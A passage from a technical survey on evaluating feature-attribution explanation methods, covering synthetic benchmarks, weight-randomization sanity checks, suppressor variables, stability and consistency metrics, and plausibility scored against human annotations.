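Researchers can also generate a whole dataset. The platform for benchmarking explanation methods described in *EXACT* (2024) includes images of random noise that contain a four-square Tetris shape. A T near the top left corner marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other, and a good explanation should highlight the shape. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists more realistic versions, including brain scans with artificial lesions. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation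 Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports experiments by Guidotti in which methods that explain a prediction with a rule missed more of the features in the true rule as the number of features grew. Methods that score features also overlooked relevant ones or weighted them wrongly.

Data like these determine which features carry information about the label, but a model can reach good accuracy in a way its designers did not expect. A transparent model avoids this problem because anyone can read its mechanism from its weights. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) used a linear model with few non-zero weights to test the Pointing Game, a metric that counts how often the pixel an explanation scores highest lies on the object in the picture. The model classified handwritten digits, and its explanation, each pixel's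 weight times its value, scored 100% on the metric.

Wang and Wang then changed the weight of the pixel in the top left corner so that it contributed most to the score of every class. All the class scores rose by the same amount, so the predictions and the accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same. The explanation still described the model's scores exactly, but its Pointing Game score fell to 0% because the metric measures how well an explanation matches where people expect the important pixels to be.

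Even a linear model does not have a single right explanation. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 3, and its average value in the data is also 3. The gradient is 2. Input times gradient is 6, which is the feature's contribution relative to a value of zero. The Shapley value is 0 if "absent" means set to the average, because it then measures the contribution relative to that average. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that it equals the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. A benchmark that uses one of these three numbers as ground truth will favour the methods that compute it.

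### Scrambling the model's weights

Researchers can also test an explanation method without knowing the right answer, as long as they know that the answer has to change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. An attribution that looks the same afterwards cannot depend on what the network had learned. The researchers randomized the weights of the image network Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. After each stage, they compared the new attribution with the original, using rank correlation and measures of image similarity.

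A second test used smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothes with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their explanations should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

The explanations from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture no matter how many layers had random weights. The picture resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model.

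For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. With signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled. When the signs were ignored, the correlation stayed well above zero and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible, because both methods multiply by the input.

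Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affected the result. A handwritten digit is the only object on a blank background, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar explanations could then be correct. They built tasks in which the two explanations ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The evidence is example pictures rather than scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

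Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that pure noise scores close to the best possible on one of the similarity measures, because two unrelated random pictures have nothing in common. Plain gradients are noisy, so some of their success on the test may come from the noise.

They also point out that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the output cannot depend on it, and a faithful explanation must give that patch a low score before and after the scrambling. In ResNet-34, whose "skip connections" carry signals past some layers, the class scores before and after scrambling a single layer were clearly correlated. This argument is weaker when every layer is random, and even then the explanations from guided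 backpropagation barely changed in Adebayo's experiments.

Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did worse than gradient methods in tests that scramble the model's weights, but much better in removal tests, which cover parts of the image. Removal tests also have faults, so this conflict doesn't show which ranking is right.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposes two repairs to the test. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The other scrambles the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, which avoids the similarity measures. Even with these repairs, the test can't fully establish faithfulness, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

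### Suppressor variables

Synthetic benchmarks usually penalise an explanation for giving a high score to a feature that carries no information about the label. However, an accurate model sometimes needs such a feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model needs the patient's age to tell whether a reading is unusually high. Age is a suppressor variable, which means it has no statistical link to the disease but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

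*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the smallest possible case. Let s be the quantity to predict and d an unrelated disturbance, and let the model see two features:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the suppressor x₂ has as large a weight as x₁, although x₂ alone reveals nothing about s. The suppressor's weight can even be the larger one. Haufe and colleagues analyse a case in which both features contain noise, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c, and only the first feature contains the signal. The best linear model has

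w₂ / w₁ = −c σ₁ / σ₂

When the correlation is .8 and the first feature has twice as much noise as the second, the uninformative feature gets a weight 1.6 times as large as the informative one. The 12 "uninformative" features in Hooker's artificial dataset can behave the same way.

If s = 1 and d = 2 in the simpler case, then x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. With a baseline of zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2. A removal test also marks x₂ as important, because setting it to zero changes the output from 1 to 3. Haufe and colleagues conclude that removal tests cannot expose the problem because, like the methods, they do not account for how the features are related in the data.

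The Shapley values above are interventional, meaning they set an absent feature to its baseline without regard to the other features. Conditional Shapley values instead estimate it from the known features. Suppose s and d are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. The expected output is then 0 if neither feature is known, 1.5 if only x₁ is known, 0 if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are. Adding x₂ first changes nothing and adding it after x₁ changes the expected output by −.5, so x₂ gets the average, −.25, while x₁ gets 1.25. Conditional values bring the suppressor's score closer to zero but do not eliminate it.

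### Explaining the model or the data

Whether −2 is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. Haufe and colleagues start from the uses that people make of attributions, such as checking a model for bias, discovering causes of disease or choosing a treatment. They argue that all of these require what they call the statistical association property:

if feature j gets a non-zero score, then feature j and the label are statistically dependent

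This rule fails for suppressors under gradients, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values. Someone who finds a high score for sex in a hiring model may conclude that the model discriminates, but the model could be using sex to remove the influence of sex from another feature.

Haufe and colleagues blame researchers' habit of inventing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards, often without stating which features a correct explanation would contain. LIME's inventors, for instance, never defined the correct features independently of LIME. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what users need to know and turn that into a formal problem, then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Researchers would improve other properties, such as robustness, last. A regulator looking for discrimination, a doctor worried about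 misleading correlations and a developer who wants to drop unused features would then have different problems to solve, and would probably need different methods.

One reply is that an explanation should report the model's weights. Changing x₂ at the model's input while leaving x₁ alone changes the output, so a score of zero for x₂ would hide a real dependence. Haufe and colleagues note, for a nearly identical example, that changing the suppressor in the world would not affect the output. In the case above, a larger d raises x₁ and x₂ equally, and the increases cancel when the model subtracts one from the other. Both statements are true because they describe different interventions.

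Chen and colleagues distinguished explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data", and tested interventional and conditional Shapley values, each on a task suited to it. In the first test, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each borrower's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when interventional values set the order, because conditional values also credit features that the model does not use but that are correlated with ones it does.

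The second test used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response, calculated as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes. The model had picked only some genes from each correlated group, so an accurate account of its weights was less useful for finding the real causes.

The reply seems right about faithfulness, but it doesn't justify the common practice of treating a faithful attribution as evidence about the world, which is what Haufe and colleagues mainly criticize.

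The statistical association property can also be too strict. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that features can be informative together without being informative separately. If the label is "yes" when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone is related to the label, but the pair determines it. A method that obeyed the property would have to give both coins a score of zero.

### From planted features to natural ones

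A method can also find a planted feature for the wrong reason. In Bastings's test, a procedure that highlighted every made-up token without looking at the model would have perfect precision. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Feature salience* by adding a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks with the mark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another with the mark on half of each, and a third with no marks.

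The first group did use the mark. Their AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph, fell from .92 to .79 when the mark no longer indicated the class. Clark and colleagues then applied five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, to the same test photographs with and without the mark. All five gave the marked area high importance for all three groups of networks, so they would have wrongly attributed the shortcut to networks that had never learned it. The presence of the mark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in that area's relative importance, while whether the mark had been linked to the class in training accounted for at most 3%.

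Two details make the result less damning. Watermarks did affect the networks trained without them, lowering their AUROC from .90 to .87 when half the test photographs had one, so some importance was justified. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, and in Adebayo's experiments the signs held much of the information about the trained weights. But many users look at unsigned maps, and for them a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that the model learned to use it. To measure how much of the highlighting comes from the input alone, one could explain a second model, trained without the planted feature, on the same inputs.

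Natural models are harder to explain than the models in even a well-controlled test, because an ordinary prediction may rest on dozens of weak, overlapping clues instead of a planted token that decides the label by itself and is always right. Some real faults do closely resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignore a film review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". A method that finds planted pairs of tokens in BERT is a reasonable choice for finding such a rating in a similar BERT model, but that success is little evidence that the method can explain a prediction based on the tone of a whole review, where nobody knows which words it should rank first.

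## Measuring stability, consistency, confidence and size

A faithful explanation can still be hard to use if, for instance, it changes completely when the input changes slightly, or gives a score to each of 800 words. Researchers measure these properties separately from faithfulness, usually with short formulas that need no human judges. Some of these formulas reach their best value for explanations that contain no information about the model.

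### Stability under small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, search the neighbourhood of an input x for the point x′ at which the explanation changes most relative to the change in the input. If φ(x) is the attribution for x and ε is the radius of the neighbourhood, then

L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

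The double bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A lower L means a more stable explanation. There is no ideal value, so L is useful only for comparing methods. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over the other test examples that lie within ε.

Every candidate x′ needs a new explanation, so the search is slow. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 explanations per input, but only 40 for LIME and a sampled version of Shapley values. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, which makes these two methods look more stable. Even so, methods that alter the input were less stable than gradient methods, and LIME did especially badly on handwritten digits. Gradient methods could be unstable too. An almost invisible change to a photograph of a dog made the saliency map look very different,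 although the model's probability for "bull mastiff" only moved from .7308 to .7307.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division:

max-sensitivity(x) = max over x′ within r of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

L and max-sensitivity give very different results on Sundararajan's example function, which levels off at x = 1. The gradient is 1 at x = .99 and 0 just past x = 1. Saliency therefore changes by 1 over a distance of .01, which makes L about 100. At x = .999, L is about 1,000. Max-sensitivity is 1 at both points. Many neural networks consist of straight-line pieces that meet at corners like this one, and Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it stays finite there. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 do much better on this function because their score rises smoothly to 1 and stays there, so L is never above 1.

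Both measures also depend on the size of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 makes any method look a thousand times more stable. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists a version of L that uses percentage changes in the explanation and the input, which removes this effect but exaggerates changes in scores that start near zero. It also lists a version that averages over the neighbourhood, so a few isolated jumps do not determine the result.

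### When an explanation should change

A method that returns the same scores for every input has an L and a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible values, but its explanations are worthless. Yeh and colleagues use this case to argue that low sensitivity cannot be the only aim.

For some models, explanations also have to be unstable to be faithful. Suppose a lender's model uses only income for applicants under 30 and only savings for everyone else. A faithful explanation would cite income for a 29-year-old and savings for a 30-year-old, even if both got the same score. A method that gave them the same explanation would be wrong about at least one of them.

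Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones such as background noise in a photograph. Someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that hold throughout the neighbourhood, and may want explanations that are more stable than the model, although these describe the single prediction less exactly.

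A high L is therefore ambiguous, because either the method or the model may be erratic. Yeh and colleagues give one way to tell: if the explanation is much more sensitive than the model's output, its infidelity must be large at some nearby input. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to remove the model's share of the instability. They compare explanations only for inputs that the model scores alike:

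OSR(x) = average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ over x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ and |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ

F is the model's raw score for the predicted class, before it is converted to a probability. Random noise is a poor source of such inputs. In one of Kiourti and colleagues' examples, noise of up to .05 per pixel changed the predicted class about half the time, and noise of up to .06 changed it 85% of the time. Instead of adding noise, they train a small image generator for each input, which takes from 46 seconds to about 3 minutes.

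They then compared well-trained and badly trained networks, which had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one, whereas OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both. This is limited evidence for OSR because the formula uses raw scores, so a method whose scores are always small would rank well for any network. A model can also produce similar outputs for different reasons, as the lender's two applicants show.

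### Making explanations smoother

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that its L can never exceed

(largest gradient of the model) / 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The limit does not depend on the number of features, and doubling the noise halves it. With enough noise it approaches zero, the value for a constant explanation.

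Moderate smoothing can also improve faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues report that SmoothGrad lowered max-sensitivity from .86 to .23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 for plain gradients on handwritten digits. The gains varied across datasets. On CIFAR-10, for gradients multiplied by the input, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 while max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real conflict is between describing the model at x and describing it on average around x, and that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed. For the function with the corner, with σ = .1, the theorem keeps L at or below 5, whereas plain gradients reached 1,000. But at x = 1.05, where the function is flat and its gradient is 0, SmoothGrad gives about .31, because nearly a third of the noisy copies land on the slope.

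Kiourti and colleagues found a less favourable result for SmoothGrad, which was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness correlation. The way they scored it may be part of the reason. Predicting the effect of removing a feature requires multiplying by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad's scores don't include that multiplication. Those of integrated gradients and input times gradient do, and both methods had higher correlations. Because of this difference, Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing scores with and without the multiplication separately.

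### Consistency between models and between inputs

Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so Atanasova and colleagues look inside the models. Their rationale consistency measures whether models with similar internal activations (the outputs of their neurons) get similar explanations for the same text. For two models M and M′ with the same architecture,

rationale consistency = rank correlation over texts x of [ D(a(M, x), a(M′, x)) , D(φ(M, x), φ(M′, x)) ]

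Here a stands for the activations, φ for the attribution and D for the absolute difference. A high positive correlation is good. The models come from five training runs with different random seeds, plus five untrained networks with random weights, so that some pairs are alike and others very different.

Dataset consistency applies the same idea to pairs of texts x and x′ and a single model:

dataset consistency = rank correlation over pairs (x, x′) of [ D(a(M, x), a(M, x′)) , D(φ(M, x), φ(M, x′)) ]

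Atanasova and colleagues use the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and 2,000 random pairs from the rest, because testing every pair would take too long. A constant explanation gets no credit on either measure, because its distances are all zero and so cannot correlate with anything.

Both measures assume that the distance between activations reflects the similarity of the reasoning, which is doubtful when the activations come from different models. For example, if two neurons in a network output 3 and 1, a copy with those neurons in the opposite order performs the same calculation, but the average absolute difference in activations is 2. A faithful method would give both networks the same explanation, which would lower its rationale consistency score. Averaging each network's activations before comparing them would fix this case, but it would also make outputs of 3 and 1 look the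 same as 2 and 2.

The problem is probably worst for networks trained from scratch, in which neuron 12 has no fixed role from one network to the next. Atanasova's BERT models all start from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons are more likely to correspond. The untrained networks can also distort the result. If they differ greatly from the trained ones in both activations and explanations, pooling the pairs can produce a high correlation from that gap alone, even if the method cannot distinguish one trained model from another.

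Dataset consistency avoids the problem of reordered neurons, since both sets of activations come from the same model. But it counts every neuron equally, including those that barely affect the output. Two reviews of the same film may produce similar activations because they share a topic, even though the model bases its predictions on different words in each.

Retraining a model can change how its features are ranked, even if the explanation method is perfectly faithful. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking of their importance to the whole model can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete (without ties) at once. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated and equally useful for predicting default. One random seed produces a model that relies more on income,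 and another produces a model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must therefore change between the two models, which makes it unstable, and completeness rules out ranking the two features as tied.

In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed in this way. Averaging the importance scores over several retrained models makes the ranking more stable. If Δ is the average gap between two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, Caraker and colleagues recommend at least

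M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

models. When σ is twice Δ, that comes to 11. Features that are truly interchangeable have a gap of zero, so no number of models can separate them and the method reports a tie. The average also describes a collection of models. A bank that has deployed only one of them may still have to explain why that one rejected an applicant.

### Confidence indication

If a model is sure of its answer, one might expect some words to have high scores for the predicted class and low scores for the others. Atanasova and colleagues test whether the scores reveal the model's confidence in this way. With two classes, they add up the differences over the words j of a text:

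SD = Σⱼ ( φⱼ for the predicted class − φⱼ for the other class )

With more classes, they use the largest, smallest and average difference. A logistic regression then predicts the model's confidence p from SD, and the measure is its average error:

confidence indication = average over texts of | p − predicted p |

A lower value is better. The measure can be misleading when a model is nearly always confident, since the regression can get a low error by predicting the average every time. On pairs of sentences from e-SNLI, random scores for a BERT model had an error of only .087. Atanasova and colleagues therefore repeat low-confidence examples in the regression's training data until each tenth of the confidence scale has the same number of examples. The error of random scores then rose to .276, compared with .158 for sampled Shapley values.

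Some methods pass this test by construction. In the toy review, the Shapley values add up to .80 for "negative" and −.80 for "positive", so SD is 1.60. Adding half of that to the baseline score of .10 gives the model's confidence, .90. The same calculation works for every review classified as negative. It would also work if "slow" had the whole .80, because SD doesn't depend on which word has which score.

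Occlusion fails the test on the same model. The model gives the reviews "awful" and "awful dreadful" the same score of .85, but the occlusion scores for "negative" add up to .75 in the first and 0 in the second. A good result on confidence indication therefore mainly tells us about the total of the scores. A reader who wants only the model's confidence can get it directly from the output.

### Uneven quality across inputs

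In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) use "robustness" differently, to mean that a method works about equally well on every input. In a test on artificial time series, they altered the 15% of points that DeepSHAP, a combination of DeepLIFT and Shapley values, ranked highest. The model's score fell by .66 on average. The fall was large for some series but close to zero for others, because the highlighted points in those series lay scattered outside the informative part.

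To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculate the skewness of the falls dₙ over all N inputs, where d̄ is their average:

skewness = [ (1/N) Σ (dₙ − d̄)³ ] / [ (1/N) Σ (dₙ − d̄)² ]^(3/2)

A strongly negative value means that most falls are large and a few are small. Wei and colleagues also measure kurtosis, which is high when most falls lie close together. Because this can also happen when most falls are near zero, they check the average first. In their tests with added noise, a sampled Shapley method got a high kurtosis by failing almost everywhere. Subhash and colleagues suggest a related comparison between groups of people, since explanations that are less accurate for one group can be unfair to it.

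### Size and cost

The usual measure of compactness is a count:

compactness = number of features i with φᵢ ≠ 0

A lower count means a shorter explanation. The count doesn't reflect how the scores are distributed, so scores of .98, .01 and .01 count the same as three equal scores. Gradient methods give nearly every pixel at least a small score, so the count means little without a cut-off. Subhash and colleagues define compactness by the mental effort an explanation requires, but the formulas they found all measure some form of size.

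The trade-off between compactness and completeness appears even in the toy review, where the two strong words hold .75 of the total Shapley value of .80, but an explanation limited to one word holds only .375. Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, measured the effect for LIME on two sets of medical records, one for predicting the progression of diabetes and one for predicting who has it. They rescaled infidelity and L so that higher is better:

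| Features in the explanation | Progression: faithfulness | Progression: stability | Diagnosis: faithfulness | Diagnosis: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .833 | .727 | 1.435 | .744 |
| 3 | .991 | .703 | .117 | .633 |
| 5 | 1.068 | .682 | −.481 | .599 |

For progression, longer explanations were more faithful and slightly less stable, as expected. For diagnosis, the shortest explanation was both the most faithful and the most stable. The number of altered copies that LIME used also varied between rows, which may partly explain this. The way Cugny and colleagues measured infidelity, with small random changes to the input, may also contribute. If these changes hardly affect the model's output, an explanation with few non-zero scores gives few false predictions. Short explanations are not always more stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's instability on images partly to its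 selection of only a few regions.

Researchers usually report the amount of computation alongside the other properties, as running time or number of operations. DeepLIFT and LRP need about as much computation as saliency, and SmoothGrad needs that much for each noisy copy. Atanasova counted operations for BERT and found that sampled Shapley values need about 330 times as many as saliency on e-SNLI, where examples average 27 words, and about 4,500 times as many on film reviews averaging 835 words.

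Measuring the properties can take longer than producing the explanation. Cugny and colleagues needed 488 seconds to measure LIME's stability and 12 seconds for its infidelity. They cut the stability measurement to 1.2 seconds by stopping once the average had settled and by reusing the worst neighbouring points from earlier searches. The stability score changed only from −70.7 to −67.6, but its standard deviation across runs rose from 0.6 to 3.1, so the faster version is less able to distinguish two methods with similar stability.

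## Measuring plausibility against human judgement

The direct way to measure plausibility is to ask people how convincing they find an explanation, but repeating such a study for every new method is expensive, and the results are hard to reproduce. Researchers therefore usually collect human annotations once and reuse them to evaluate any number of methods. Annotators mark the words or image regions that justify a label, and a program computes how well each explanation overlaps with these marks.

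### Datasets with human marks

*e-SNLI* (2018) is a large collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is "contradiction", and annotators marked the words "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Movie Reviews, an older dataset, consists of long positive and negative reviews. Annotators marked an average of about 56 words in each review.

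In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, annotators also marked the words that justified the label, on average 5.5 words in a post of about 23.

*ERASER* puts seven datasets, including e-SNLI and Movie Reviews, into one format. The others cover tasks such as checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER), answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and reading reports of clinical trials. In some of these datasets, annotators marked only enough evidence to support the label. An explanation that includes other good evidence then gets a worse score, so *ERASER* added more complete marks for parts of three datasets. Annotators mark evidence in images less often than in text, and researchers often use the outline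 of the labelled object instead, as in the Pointing Game.

### Overlap metrics

Let R be the set of words that an explanation selects and H the set that people marked. If |R| is the number of words in R, then

precision = |R ∩ H| / |R|

recall = |R ∩ H| / |H|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

intersection over union (IoU) = |R ∩ H| / |R ∪ H|

*ERASER* also reports IOU F1, which is computed from matching snippets instead of single words. A selected snippet is a match if its IoU with a marked snippet is above .5.

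These metrics need a cut-off to turn an attribution into a set of words. To avoid choosing one, a tester can move the cut-off down the ranking one word at a time and plot precision against recall. The area under this precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is high when the marked words come first. Average precision estimates the same area in steps:

average precision = (1/|H|) Σ over marked words w of the precision among all words ranked no lower than w

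Suppose annotators marked "awful" and "dreadful" in the toy review. Shapley values rank these two words first and score 1 on every metric. Occlusion ranks "slow" first, then "awful", then "dreadful". Only one of its top two words is marked, so precision, recall and token F1 are all ½. R and H share one word and contain three in total, so IoU is ⅓, which is too low to count as a match. Precision is ½ at "awful" and ⅔ at "dreadful", so the average precision is (½ + ⅔) / 2 = .58. Joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines gives an AUPRC of only .42, so average precision and AUPRC are not interchangeable for short texts.

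A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. Atanasova and colleagues measured mean average precision and found that random scores got .297 on e-SNLI, .079 on Movie Reviews and .573 on a set of tweets in which people had marked about half the words. A result of .19 is therefore good on Movie Reviews, where it is more than twice the chance level, while .57 on the tweets is no better than chance.

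The choice of metric can change which explanations look plausible. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on HateXplain in ten ways and used its attention weights as explanations. Across the ten versions, the correlation between IOU F1 and AUPRC was about .01. One version had an IOU F1 of .141 and an AUPRC of .745, while another had .495 and .239.

### Good scores without consulting the model

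The main objection to these metrics is that annotators justify the label they think is right. They know nothing about the model, so their marks cannot show why the model chose its label. When the model is wrong, the marks support an answer it did not give. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using either human marks or correct labels to evaluate faithfulness.

A procedure that doesn't use the model at all could do well on some of these datasets. In HateXplain, the three content words that annotators marked most often in hateful posts occur in 30% of those posts, and the corresponding figure for offensive posts is 47%. A program that highlighted every word on a short list of slurs would often match the annotators' marks. In e-SNLI, annotators marked 18% of the words, and *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that a large share of these were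 verbs, nouns and adjectives. Highlighting such words in every sentence would probably beat chance.

Atanasova and colleagues' results for networks with random weights support the objection. On e-SNLI, saliency had a mean average precision of .41 for an untrained LSTM and .50 for a trained one, so more than half of the improvement over random scores did not depend on what the network had learned. On Movie Reviews, the two scores were almost identical (.106 and .108), though the trained LSTM was also poor at classifying the reviews. The gap was much larger for BERT on e-SNLI, where saliency scored .26 for the untrained model and .61 for the trained one. Agreement with humans therefore sometimes depends on what the model has learned.

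The opposite error is to give a bad score to a faithful explanation of a strange model, as happened earlier with the Pointing Game. Wang and Wang also took an untrained image network, VGG-16, and imperceptibly changed ImageNet photographs until the network classified 99.96% of them correctly. Its GradCAM maps did not pick out the objects, whereas those of a trained network did. The untrained network's maps looked poor because it had no concept of the objects and was responding to the invisible changes.

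The marks also depend on the instructions to annotators. According to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, e-SNLI annotators could mark only the second sentence of a neutral pair, partly to keep them from confusing the two sentences. They also had to focus on parts of the first sentence that the second did not repeat. A faithful explanation of a model that detects entailment by looking for repeated words would therefore get a low score.

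The marked words also do not necessarily show why the annotators chose a label. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for their choices even though the experimenters had secretly switched the outcomes. In HateXplain, the person who marked the words was sometimes not the person who had labelled the post.

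### The case for plausibility

Defenders of these metrics can reply that an explanation must also be usable. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, point out that people may be unable to act on a faithful explanation because they cannot understand it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* argues that although a plausible rationale can communicate a possible reason, help annotators or suggest a hypothesis, it does not show what produced the decision.

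This reply justifies measuring whether people understand explanations, but overlap with human marks is a poor substitute for doing so. Atanasova and colleagues assume that explanations closer to the marks are easier to understand. Yet the word "Posting" in LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was easy to understand, and it was useful because nobody would have marked it. High overlap shows that an explanation contains the words readers expect, which may make them trust it without helping them use it.

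### Evidence of conflict

*ERASER* compared attention weights with LIME on all seven datasets. LIME had higher comprehensiveness on every one, but attention had higher AUPRC on five. The table shows four of the datasets, with random scores for comparison.

| | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: LIME | AUPRC: random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | .525 | .073 | .074 | .010 | .028 |
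| Movie Reviews | .417 | .280 | .259 | .129 | .187 |
| FEVER | .235 | .291 | .244 | .037 | .212 |
| e-SNLI | .395 | .513 | .357 | .105 | .437 |

Someone choosing by AUPRC would pick attention for film reviews, although removing the words LIME selects affects the model more. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME is better on both measures, so the two properties do not always favour different methods.

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, were more optimistic, concluding that a method can be both faithful and plausible. They applied six explanation methods to BERT and RoBERTa models for sentiment, intent and topic classification. Since expert annotations are hard to obtain, they gave the language model GPT-4 each text with its label and had it rank the words by importance. Shapley values and LIME did best on removal tests, and on the sentiment and intent datasets, over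 60% of their top four words matched GPT-4's.

Using GPT-4 as the reference weakens this conclusion, because the evidence that GPT-4 represents people is a comparison with one researcher on 74 to 86 texts for each model and dataset. The rank correlations with that researcher were fairly high, from .71 to .86. But the sentiment and intent texts averaged only 7 to 9 words, so two random selections of four words would share roughly half of them. An overlap of just over 60% is not much better, and Lu and Ma describe the correlations between full rankings as weak.

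GPT-4's own rankings also did surprisingly well on the removal tests. For BERT on topic classification, they had a comprehensiveness of .58, compared with .22 for integrated gradients, .44 for attention and .89 for Shapley values. GPT-4 had no access to BERT, so this suggests that BERT relied largely on words that any competent reader would choose. When a model relies on such words, faithful explanations will be plausible too. The study therefore provides little evidence about models that rely on shortcuts, where faithfulness and plausibility are most likely to conflict.

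Training a model on human marks can make its explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. Mathew and colleagues trained the attention weights of an LSTM to match the marks in HateXplain. The AUPRC of its attention rose from .643 to .841, but comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, hardly changed (.278 to .281). When they gave the marks more weight in training, plausibility improved further and comprehensiveness fell. The same training lowered the AUPRC of BERT's attention from .778 to .626, so it does not reliably improve plausibility.

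Two papers found no dependable link between how plausible a model's explanations are and how the model works. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined training that guides a model's explanations and concluded that better plausibility does not imply less reliance on shortcuts, and that better behaviour does not imply more plausible explanations. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compared agreement with human marks and "circuit retention", which concerns how well one can recover the parts of a network responsible for its behaviour. RoBERTa models often did well on agreement and poorly on retention, while several BERT models showed the opposite. Averaging plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy into a single score, as *REFER* (2023) does, can therefore hide a loss of faithfulness behind a gain in plausibility.

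### Disagreement among annotators

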